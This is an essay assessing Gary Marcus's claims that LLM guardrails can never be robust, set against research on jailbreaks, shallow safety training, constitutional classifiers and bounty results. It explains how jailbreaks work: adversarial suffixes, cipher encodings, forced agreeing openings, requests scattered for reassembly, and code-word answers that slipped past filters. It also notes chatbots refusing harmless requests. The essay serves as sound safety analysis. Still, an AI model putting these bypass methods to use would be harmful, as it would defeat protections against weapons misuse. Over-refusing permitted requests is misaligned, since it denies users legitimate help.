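# Gary Marcus's claims that LLM guardrails cannot be made robust, 2023–2025

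## What Marcus claimed, and what would count as robust

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, author and entrepreneur who has written about flaws in neural networks since 1992. Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, introduced him as one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI. Between February 2023 and August 2025, Marcus argued in his newsletter, Marcus on AI, that the protections on chatbots such as ChatGPT are superficial, that people will keep finding ways around them, and that the underlying technology will never be secure.

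That technology is the large language model (LLM), a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Learning to predict text does not by itself teach a model to treat a request for a poison recipe differently from a request for a cake recipe. Developers therefore add *safety training*, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, often using human ratings of its answers. *Guardrails* is a broader term for everything meant to stop a model from giving harmful output, including safety training and filters around the model. A *jailbreak* is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its guardrails should prevent. A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that defeats the guardrails across a wide range of harmful requests. To find weaknesses, companies use *red-teaming*, in which they attack their own system or let outsiders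 attack it.

### The posts, 2023 to 2025

Marcus had the outline of his position soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In an article that Communications of the ACM republished, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis described a patch that OpenAI had rushed out after the chatbot gave sexist and racist answers. They granted that the patch "works to some extent", but people were already bypassing the guardrails by wording their requests indirectly, and in other cases the guardrails made ChatGPT absurdly over-cautious.

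Marcus made the full claim in February 2023, in *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness*. He compared ChatGPT with Galactica, a model that Meta had withdrawn within days of its release because it produced toxic text with almost no effort from the user. ChatGPT mostly did not, which Marcus attributed to guardrails that were "only skin deep". His evidence was a handful of jailbreaks that other people had sent him. Shira Eisenberg had obtained violent text while red-teaming, and a software engineer named Shawn Oakley had obtained political conspiracy theories and vaccine misinformation, including invented studies. Marcus argued that all that matters to ChatGPT is "superficial similarity, defined over sequences of words". He thought the model refuses when an input resembles text that human raters marked as bad, without understanding why violence is wrong. He fully expected OpenAI to fix the failure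 he was showing, but wrote that others would soon turn up "because the patches are invariably superficial".

In this essay, "guardrails" means little more than safety training. According to Marcus, only reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, kept the output from being worse. This narrow meaning matters because Marcus kept using the word after companies had begun to put other defences around their models.

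Shortly afterwards, Marcus conceded in *The threat of automated misinformation is only getting worse* that the guardrails on Microsoft's new Bing chatbot stopped anyone who simply asked for misinformation. Oakley got it anyway, with a paragraph-long prompt that used what he called "standard techniques".

On 27 July 2023, researchers published a way to break through a chatbot's guardrails by adding an *adversarial suffix*, a string found by automated search that makes a model more likely to comply (The New York Times, 2023). Marcus seems not to have commented on it. No title listed in *Sitemap*, an incomplete index of his newsletter's posts for the year, refers to it (Marcus, 2023). *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, published two weeks after the result, does not mention it either, although Marcus wrote there that "we still really cannot guarantee" that a given system will be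 honest, harmless or helpful.

In February 2024, Marcus criticized guardrails that misfire. Google's Gemini was drawing popes and Apollo astronauts who never existed, and it was also refusing some ordinary requests. (A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a *false positive*.) In *Has Google gone too woke?*, Marcus argued that sensible guardrails would need a "commonsense understanding of history, culture, and human values", and that this understanding had not improved as models got larger. In the subtitle, he came about as close as he does to giving a time frame, writing that things were "unlikely to get much better anytime soon".

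Marcus made his most absolute statement on 2 April 2024, in a post whose title begins "An unending array of jailbreaking". He was responding to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), published hours earlier, which described an attack that exploits the very long inputs newer models accept. Marcus wrote that companies patch some attacks, but there will very likely always be more, and nobody has a complete list. He argued that because nobody knows exactly how LLMs work, "nobody can ever issue strong guarantees around them". He added that secure, trustworthy AI could be a great thing, "but LLMs will never be that".

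In October 2024 Marcus responded to two more papers, one on an attack that made chatbots leak users' personal details and the other on jailbreaks of robots controlled by LLMs. He wrote in *When it comes to security, LLMs are like Swiss cheese* that after years of jailbreaks the industry "has nothing like a robust response". He reprinted the opening of his February 2023 essay and added that nothing since had changed his view. In a January 2025 paper on its red-teaming, Microsoft wrote that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". Marcus responded in *LLMs amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones* that "Even Microsoft sees it". Microsoft's claim is much weaker than his, because security work that is never complete can still make a system much harder to attack.

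Marcus (2025) made his claim about progress most plainly in a post of 22 June 2025, *LLMs: Dishonest, unpredictable and potentially dangerous*. Anthropic instructs its model Claude not to help anyone build biological weapons, but Marcus wrote that people can readily coax it into helping "with a bit of jailbreaking". He argued that Claude does not understand its instructions and cannot keep to them. This had been true of LLMs from the start, he wrote, "But it is not getting better." He did not discuss *classifier safeguards*, which are separate models (or components that read the main model's internal state) that block or divert harmful exchanges. That February, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had described a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

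Marcus wrote the last post in the series, *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* (17 August 2025), with Nathan Hamiel of the firm Kudelski Security. Its subject is narrower than that of the earlier posts. It covers coding agents, which are LLM-based tools that write and run software, often with wide access to a developer's machine. Marcus and Hamiel (2025) worried most about *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or a code file. "No one patch would be enough, or even a thousand," they wrote, because there are too many variations of the attack.

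It also contains more qualifications than anything else he published on the subject, perhaps because a security professional helped write it. Marcus and Hamiel call the failures of ordinary chatbots "to some degree addressable by guardrails", and they are pessimistic about patches "given current implementations of the technology". Hamiel and a colleague had reported security holes to several vendors, two of whom closed them, at least for the time being. Marcus and Hamiel's advice includes adding guardrails and giving agents less autonomy and less access to files, though they doubt this would stop a motivated thief.

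### Four claims, and the steps between them

The posts run together four claims that call for different evidence:

1. Safety training works by surface similarity of text, without understanding (February 2023).
2. New jailbreaks will always follow patches (February 2023, and again in April 2024).
3. Defences are not improving (implied in October 2024, explicit in June 2025).
4. Language models can never be secure (April 2024).

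Marcus never sets out the steps that lead from surface similarity to "never secure", so the reader has to supply them. Even if safety training does work by surface similarity, an endless supply of jailbreaks follows only if the same harmful request can take endlessly many forms, some of those forms look unlike anything the training covered, the model can still interpret those forms well enough to give a useful answer, and attackers can find them with an amount of effort they are willing to make.

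The claim that a request can take endless forms is the safest of these. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini said there are "a million and one ways" to put the same question to a model that at first refused it, in remarks that the software developer Simon Willison posted on his blog (Willison, 2024). How much effort it takes to find a wording that works is much less certain, and it can change from one year's defences to the next.

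Other researchers have argued, more cautiously, that jailbreaks may be endless. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, likened safety training to the arms race in cybersecurity, in which defenders patch the specific mechanism of each attack while "many similar attack vectors might remain". They blamed *current* safety training and defenders who do not look for principled mechanisms, so their argument leaves room for better methods.

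Marcus needs three further premises to conclude "never secure". The first is that nothing outside the model can catch what gets past its refusals. The second is that no future training method can give a language model anything better than surface similarity to rely on. The third is that "secure" means no attack ever succeeds.

The many-shot work, which prompted the "never" post, is a counterexample to the premise about outside defences. Anthropic first tried retraining the model to refuse such attacks, but they still worked once the attacker supplied more text. When Anthropic instead classified and modified each prompt before the model received it, the *attack success rate* (the share of attempted attacks that obtain the forbidden output) fell in one case from 61% to 2%. The filter did this without making the model's own refusals any deeper, so a product can become much harder to break even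 if its safety training is as shallow as Marcus thinks.

Marcus could reply that the filter probably relies on surface similarity too, and that people will jailbreak it as well. That may well be right, and 2% is not zero. But the attacker now needs an input that both gets past the filter and works on the model. One has to measure how much harder such an input is to find, because calling both defences superficial does not answer that question.

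Researchers whom Willison (2026) quoted in June expect defence against prompt injection to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless LLMs achieve "genuine role perception", roughly a real grasp of whose words they are reading. Marcus's "never" allows no such exception, and he gave no argument that future training cannot produce this perception.

Refuting Marcus's claim about surface similarity would not refute his claim about security either. Even if safety training gave models a real understanding of harm, LLMs might still be insecure, just as bank clerks understand fraud and still get fooled by con artists. In April 2024 Marcus based "never" on a different argument, that nobody knows how LLMs work and so nobody can offer guarantees. This seems a good reason not to trust an LLM with anything important, but a weaker reason to predict that attackers will get in, since a system nobody has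 analysed may still be reasonably secure.

Marcus's statements appear to conflict on whether guardrails can ever be perfected. In his 2023 essay he wrote of "an ethical guardrail that will take years to perfect", which suggests that somebody might perfect it. In April 2024 he wrote "never", but in October 2024 he quoted the sentence about years again and stood by it. The likeliest explanation is that he expected the perfected guardrail to belong to another kind of AI, since in June 2025 he saw "a barely-distinct-from-zero hope" of taming LLMs and put his own hope in building alternatives that follow human instructions better. If so, his claim was about LLMs, and other kinds of AI could still turn out to be securable.

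### Three standards of robustness

People who argue about whether a model is robust often use different standards, and the same test result can meet one and fail another.

One standard is a low attack success rate. This rate is easy to measure and to compare across years, but it depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose to run. A defence can do well against last year's attacks and still do badly against someone who invents a new one.

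Guardrails could also count as robust if breaking them took an attacker a lot of time, money or skill. Marcus himself appealed to the effort required when he complained that a bad actor could "easily" get round Bing's guardrails with tricks from the open web. Public contests give a rough idea of that effort. The Decoder (2025) reported that when Anthropic invited people to break its classifiers in February 2025, participants spent six days, some 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of collective effort before one of them got through all eight levels.

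The strictest standard is that no attack succeeds. Willison applies it to software in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, writing that "In application security, 99% is a failing grade" because an adversary will look for the remaining 1%. Marcus and Hamiel apply the same standard to coding agents, because "it's game over" if an attacker runs their own code on a developer's machine even once.

All three standards also depend on what counts as a successful attack. In an earlier Anthropic test, a participant won only by finding a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. Willison (2025) was disappointed by this, because a jailbreak that worked on some of the ten would also have exposed worrying gaps. The question arose again in June 2026, with more at stake, after the US government moved against Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over a reported bypass. Anthropic's statement,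 which Willison (2026) reproduced, called it a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". That is a reasonable defence if the standard is the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, but not if the standard is zero successful attacks.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the standards are. Suppose that each attempt on a system succeeds with probability 0.001, so that the guardrails stop 99.9% of attacks. One attempt fails with probability 0.999. If the attempts are independent, 3,000 of them all fail with probability 0.999^3000, which is about 5%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

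1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95, or about 95%.

This system is excellent by the success-rate standard, but a patient attacker will almost certainly break it. If the developer cuts the attack success rate to 0.0001, the chance that 3,000 attempts include a success drops to about 26%, and the attacker needs around 30,000 attempts to get back to 95%. A success rate ten times lower means ten times the work for the attacker, so a gain by one standard is also a gain by another. By the same calculation, Anthropic's many-shot figures mean that the attacker goes from needing one or two tries on average to needing fifty. That improvement is real, but it is useless to anyone who must prevent every breach.

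Real attempts are not independent, and later ones can become more or less likely to succeed. As Marcus and Davis noted early on, LLMs have some randomness and can answer the same prompt differently on another day, so repeating a prompt is partly an independent attempt. But attackers also learn from what failed, which improves their later attempts. They share what works, so one person's success can make the next person's nearly certain. Defenders, meanwhile, can close an account or patch a hole halfway through a campaign.

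An average success rate of 0.001 could mean that every method works one time in a thousand, or that one method in a thousand always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who picks a method at random and repeats it 3,000 times has a 0.1% chance of getting in, far below the 95% chance in the first case. An attacker who already knows the right method needs only one attempt.

Dated test results can count against some of Marcus's claims much more than others. "It is not getting better" is the most open to refutation, because one can run comparable attacks on defences from before and after June 2025 and see whether the attacks succeed less often or take more effort. His claim about surface similarity concerns how safety training works in existing models, so experiments on those models can count against it, though people will disagree about what would show "understanding".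 His claim that new jailbreaks will always follow patches is much harder to refute. Each new jailbreak confirms it, and a quiet year does not strictly refute it, although he did write "soon enough" in 2023, and longer and longer gaps would fit poorly with that phrase.

"Never secure" is the hardest of the four claims to refute if it means that some attack will always succeed, since no number of failed attacks rules out a later success. The cost standard makes the claim falsifiable, because a defence that costs more to break than the prize is worth would count against it, for that prize. Marcus did not say which standard he meant, and he gave no probability or deadline for any of the four claims. The closest he came to a number was the "barely-distinct-from-zero hope" of June 2025, which referred to taming LLMs in general, including their fabrications and failures to follow instructions.

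## Is safety training superficial?

When Marcus called ChatGPT's guardrails "only skin deep", he meant that the model reacts to the wording of a request and not to its meaning. If so, it will refuse one phrasing and answer another that asks for the same thing. But safety training could be superficial in other ways. It might change only the opening words of an answer, so that a model that doesn't start with a refusal answers as if it had never been trained to refuse. Or it might leave the harmful knowledge in place, where the right prompt can draw it out. A model can have one of these weaknesses without the others. For example, it could understand exactly what a poisoner is asking for and still have knowledge about poisons that a prompt could extract.

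In July 2023, two research papers provided much better evidence than the jailbreaks Marcus had relied on, and most of it supported him.

### The adversarial suffixes of 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated jailbreaking, which until then had mostly taken human ingenuity. Its program attached an arbitrary string to a harmful request, tried many small changes to the string, and kept those that made the model more likely to begin its answer with an agreeing phrase. The program only had to target this opening, not any particular harmful text, because a model that begins by agreeing will usually go on to comply.

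The search needs access to a model's internal workings, so the researchers ran it on *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. They used versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, and tuned each adversarial suffix on 25 harmful requests at once so that it would also work on new ones. They then tested the suffixes on closed commercial models with 388 other requests. The table gives the attack success rates, counting an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked.

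| Model | Request alone | With suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

This way of counting favours the attacker. The best single suffix worked on GPT-4 only 34.5% of the time, and for PaLM 2 the researchers drew eight answers per request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that these models judged requests by their meaning, since a string of near-gibberish hardly changes what a request means. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had still failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them through.

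Claude 2 does not fit a uniform verdict. Suffixes that worked on nearly half the requests to the first Claude worked on about one in fifty to its successor. Zou and colleagues suspected that the comparison between companies was misleading, because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, so a suffix tuned on Vicuna would suit OpenAI's models especially well. That may explain why GPT-3.5 did so badly, but it does not explain the gap between the two Claudes. (The gap is not a clean before-and-after measurement either, since the first Claude in the test was the lighter "Instant" version.)

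Claude 2 was still far from secure. It complied when the researchers had a short preparatory exchange with it before sending the request and the suffix. They also expected attackers to get around what looked like a content filter in Claude's chat interface. The 2% figure therefore reflects resistance to suffixes developed on other models, not to jailbreaks in general.

Zou and colleagues, who had built the attack, observed that newer models seemed harder to attack and asked whether training on such attacks, or simply more ordinary safety training, might help. They left the question open, writing that it was unclear how to address the challenge adequately "(if at all)". Marcus was more certain than they were, writing "never" the following April.

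### Why refusals failed

The other paper of that month tried to explain jailbreaks. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes.

They called one *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, the attacker may demand an enthusiastic opening after which a refusal would read oddly. On GPT-4 this worked for 22% of the harmful requests in a small test set. It worked for only 6% when the researchers demanded a neutral greeting instead, which suggests that the enthusiasm made the attack more effective.

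The other cause was *mismatched generalization*. A model learns from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it gains abilities that the safety training doesn't address. GPT-4 could read requests written in a standard computer encoding that looks like random letters and digits, and an attack using this encoding succeeded on 34% of requests. The attack mostly failed on the smaller GPT-3.5, but only because that model could not read the encoding.

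Simple attacks like these each worked on a minority of requests. Combining several raised the success rate on GPT-4 to 94%. For each of the 32 requests in the set, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3.

Mismatched generalization is close to what Marcus had described. The paper's best support for him may be a false positive. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but it also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play format. It seems to have learned to recognize the format rather than harmful requests.

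Competing objectives fit Marcus's account less well. A model could detect that a request is harmful and still comply because it gives more weight to the rest of the prompt. A better grasp of the request would not necessarily fix this.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger would not solve either problem and could make mismatched generalization worse, because safety training would have to cover every new ability. They noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions written in a certain simple cipher, but that GPT-5 might. They proposed making safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself.

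### The first few words

The clearest evidence that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins came a year later, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared two open-weight chat models, Llama-2 and Gemma, with their versions from before safety training. Llama-2 opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The version without safety training answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with the most effective refusal phrase. Text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to give harmful instructions, so a model can look safe just by learning to open with one.

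They also measured how far the predictions of the trained and untrained versions diverged at each token (a word or piece of a word) of a harmful answer. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. To see why this matters, write the probability of a harmful answer as a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful first token) × P(the rest, given that first token).

Suppose safety training cuts the probability that a model starts a harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the probability that it continues once started at 0.9. The overall probability of a harmful answer drops from 0.45 to 0.0009, but an attacker who can force the first token still gets the rest of the answer 90% of the time.

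When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2 went on to produce harmful text 42.1% of the time. Adversarial suffixes exploit the same weakness, because they are optimized only to make the model begin by agreeing.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer then worked only 2.8% of the time, and the success rate of adversarial suffixes on Zou and colleagues' benchmark fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Refusal was therefore shallow partly because of the training examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

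Commercial developers had not solved the problem by late 2025. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time once the researchers had supplied 100 tokens of a harmful answer. But they also found information about the harm in the internal state of open-weight models. When they inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer, a simple classifier reading that state could tell harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. Inserting the marker also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to more than 95%, even 500 tokens into a harmful answer.

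This is good evidence that refusal is shallow, in the sense that it depends on a response's opening words, and some evidence that something inside the model tracks harm. It doesn't prove that the model understands harm, because the classifier may be picking up vocabulary that harmful conversations share.

### The knowledge that stays behind

Safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, and after six training steps its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Six steps cannot teach a model much about crime, so Llama-2 must already have had most of the knowledge in those answers. The deeper safety training that Qi and colleagues tested did not reliably prevent this. Recent models also keep most of their abilities when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*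 that Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% of its benchmark performance.

Safety training is superficial in the sense that it leaves a model with knowledge it refuses to share, but this is the least damning sense of the word. A chemistry teacher also knows things she declines to share, and nobody thinks her scruples are shallow for that reason. The remaining knowledge mainly shows that safety depends entirely on the model's refusal, which is a serious problem if an attacker can retrain the model and a smaller one if the attacker can only send it messages.

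### Teaching a model the rules

Ordinary safety training shows a model which answers people prefer and leaves it to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes a method meant to go beyond learning from examples by teaching the text of the safety policy to a reasoning model, one that writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI first trains the model to be helpful. It then generates example answers by showing a model the relevant policy, so that the written reasoning refers to it. OpenAI trains the model on these examples with the policy text removed, so the model has to recall the rules itself. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that comply with the policy, as judged by another model that can see it.

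OpenAI illustrated its approach with a request written in the cipher that GPT-4 could not reliably follow. The model o1 decodes the request, identifies the attempt to trick it, works through the policy and refuses. Wei and colleagues had feared that a model able to read the cipher would obey the request. One example chosen by the developer proves little, but OpenAI also reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. If o1 had only become more likely to refuse oddly worded requests, it would have refused more harmless ones.

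Outside tests have had broadly similar results. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 kinds of attack on ten models. The average attack success rate was 59.2% on GPT-3.5 and 16.8% on o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained with deliberative alignment. On o1-mini, an attack using ciphers worked 0.5% of the time, but one that disguises a harmful request as a legitimate task worked 68.5% of the time. Being newer does not by itself explain o1-mini's lower average, because DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, both released later, averaged about 62%. However, the test cannot isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, since o1-mini had other protections.

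The method may also work less well when a small model learns from a larger one's reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small open-weight models this way and found that the models' unsafe answers stayed close to what they would have produced before the training. When the researchers repeated the requests that had led to unsafe answers, many got a safe answer more than half the time.

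### Old disguises, new models

Adversarial suffixes found on one model now rarely work on the leading closed models, at least in the one recent test that bears directly on the question. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran the 2023 search method on a small Qwen model and tried the resulting strings on other models. The strings worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 22–36% on larger Qwen models. They were meant to hijack an agent through prompt injection, not to extract forbidden answers. The test also cannot rule out that other suffixes would work on GPT-5, because outsiders cannot run the search on GPT-5 directly.

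Disguises that change a request's wording but not its meaning test Marcus's claim more directly. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried encodings, ciphers, split-up words, role-play and encyclopedia-style framings on two Anthropic models, with nearly 47,000 attempts on each. They worked 0.17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. In 2023, asking GPT-4 for an encyclopedia-style article had worked on 38% of requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

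Attacks that change the apparent purpose of a request succeed more often. When Franco had another model reword each request persuasively, a single attempt worked 3.0% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on the newer Fable 5.1 (though a different model did the rewording for Fable 5.1). Searches that kept revising the request in response to refusals had success rates of 5–9%. Safety training may not fully explain these low rates, since Fable 5 gave no reply to over 40% of the attempts in one such search, possibly because of other guardrails.

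The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is wider for some other companies' models. *aiXamine* (2026), which scores models for safety out of 100, gave Gemini 3 a score of 94.9 against a fixed set of jailbreaks but 20 against an attacker that keeps rewriting its prompt. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports that disguises a model resists one at a time can still succeed when combined.

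### Does being fooled show a lack of understanding?

Marcus treated jailbreaks as evidence that models do not understand what they are refusing. But bank clerks who understand fraud still get fooled, so whether a jailbreak shows a lack of understanding depends on the trick used.

A pharmacist who is fooled by an excellent forged prescription into handing over a controlled drug can still understand why the drug is restricted and be wrong only about the customer. But if a pharmacist refused a customer's request in English, then agreed when the customer made it in Morse code, which the pharmacist reads fluently, or added a line of nonsense to it, most people would conclude that the pharmacist was following a rule about words.

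Many jailbreaks in 2023 hid the request in an encoding such as Morse code, and Marcus's description was largely right for that year's models. The attacks that still work against the strongest models of 2026 look more like a forged prescription and rely on false claims. A chatbot usually can't check whether someone who claims to be a nurse is one, so even a model that understood harm very well would sometimes help the wrong person.

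Marcus could answer that a large enough collection of surface patterns would produce the same results, with gaps wherever developers had not thought to train the model. Combined disguises do succeed, as one would expect if he were right. However, his 2023 account implied that rewording a request should usually get past a refusal. That was still often true of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, but the familiar disguises almost never work on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

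## How much harder jailbreaking became

When Marcus wrote in June 2025 that LLMs were not getting better, Anthropic already had separate models filtering Claude's inputs and outputs. This defence did not depend on Claude itself refusing a request. Whether Marcus was right about progress depends largely on how much work it takes to get past these filters and how many harmless requests they block.

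### How constitutional classifiers work

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because each one starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English about allowed and forbidden content. In Anthropic's chemical weapons example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Stating what is allowed keeps the filter from blocking most of chemistry.

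A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests covering both halves of the list, along with answers. Anthropic multiplies this material by paraphrasing it, translating it and rewriting it in known jailbreak styles, and has a model invent further attacks. It adds a pool of harmless examples and trains two classifiers on the result. The input classifier reads the whole prompt, while the output classifier estimates after each token Claude writes whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new training data.

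Qi and colleagues had found that safety training mostly affects an answer's opening words. The output classifier addresses this weakness by checking every token, so an attacker who tricks Claude into starting a harmful answer still has to get the rest past the classifier.

In an automated test on jailbreaks held back from training, the classifiers cut the attack success rate against Claude from about 86% to under 5%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

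### Two bounties and a public demo

Automated tests only include attacks that somebody thought of beforehand, so Anthropic also paid people to invent new ones. In 2024 it invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, and nobody got more than six with detail similar to that model's. One entry appeared to succeed, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged the response.

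This prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions. The figures of 95% and 0.38 points come from a later classifier, which the 405 people never attacked. Anthropic's January 2025 paper therefore showed that one filter could resist determined people and that another was practical to use, but it did not show that a single filter could do both.

Anthropic did worse in its public demo in February 2025, when four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. It paid the winners $55,000 in total.

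In May 2025 Anthropic opened another bounty, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the classifiers around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic later reported that red-teamers had made 695,000 attempts on these classifiers and found 13 serious jailbreaks, meaning ones that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find.

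### A cheaper and stronger successor

Many of the successful attacks had worked because each classifier checked only half of the conversation. Some attackers scattered a request through innocent-looking material and had Claude reassemble it. Others got Claude to answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the question. The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026), has an *exchange classifier* that checks the request and answer together.

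An exchange classifier on its own took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. Anthropic reduced this with a *probe*, a simple calculation on Claude's internal state that adds very little compute because Claude has already produced that state. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the full classifier, and the final verdict combines the two scores. The table compares the old pair with three versions of the new design.

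| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the most impressive result here. Anthropic's 40-fold figure uses the compute-heavy exchange classifier as its baseline, but the final system still needs nearly 30 times less compute than the old pair of classifiers. The fall in refusals is less dramatic than it sounds, because Anthropic compared the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of January 2025, and the old pair had already reached 0.073%.

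The evidence on robustness is weaker. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence, with eight serious jailbreaks compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. These calculations are rough because the attempts are not truly independent.

No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence. Experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty therefore mainly shows how far that group of attackers got.

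Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of the kind that had got past the old pair of filters. An attacker may get past the filter but receive faulty instructions, though the difference between the two scores suggests that better disguises would reduce accuracy less.

### The UK institute's timings

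All these figures come from Anthropic, which wrote the questions and decided what counted as success. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacks several companies' systems with their cooperation. The best evidence that defences improved is in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one in the later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

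UK AISI did not name the two systems, so they may come from different companies. If they do, some of the gap reflects how much each company cared about the problem. But UK AISI attributed the progress it had seen to new layers of defence, including OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's classifiers, and to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster.

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Seven hours is only one working day for an expert and would hardly slow down a government weapons programme, although UK AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

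Progress was also uneven. Some recent systems still fell to basic, publicly available jailbreaks, and defences outside biology had improved much less. More capable models were not reliably harder to break either, since capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. That supports Marcus's 2024 claim that models were not gaining the understanding guardrails need as they got larger. The improvement came mostly from companies spending money and effort on defence.

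Biological weapons were therefore an especially poor example for Marcus to choose in June 2025. A month earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with constitutional classifiers that covered them. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, lacked these classifiers, so his claim that people could readily coax Claude into helping may have been fair for that model. For a model with the classifiers, "readily" is hard to reconcile with an average of 27 hours per universal jailbreak, though attackers could get small pieces of forbidden information with less work.

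### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted organizations could use because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considered Fable 5 fit for public release because of its guardrails. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system hands certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Like Constitutional Classifiers++, the hacking safeguards use a probe followed by a classifier.

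Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the same automated red-teamer tried to get each of three models to complete a set of short hacking tasks. When blocked, it could start again or break a task into pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic had also used automated attackers to train the classifiers, so an attacker unlike those used in training might complete more than 5%.

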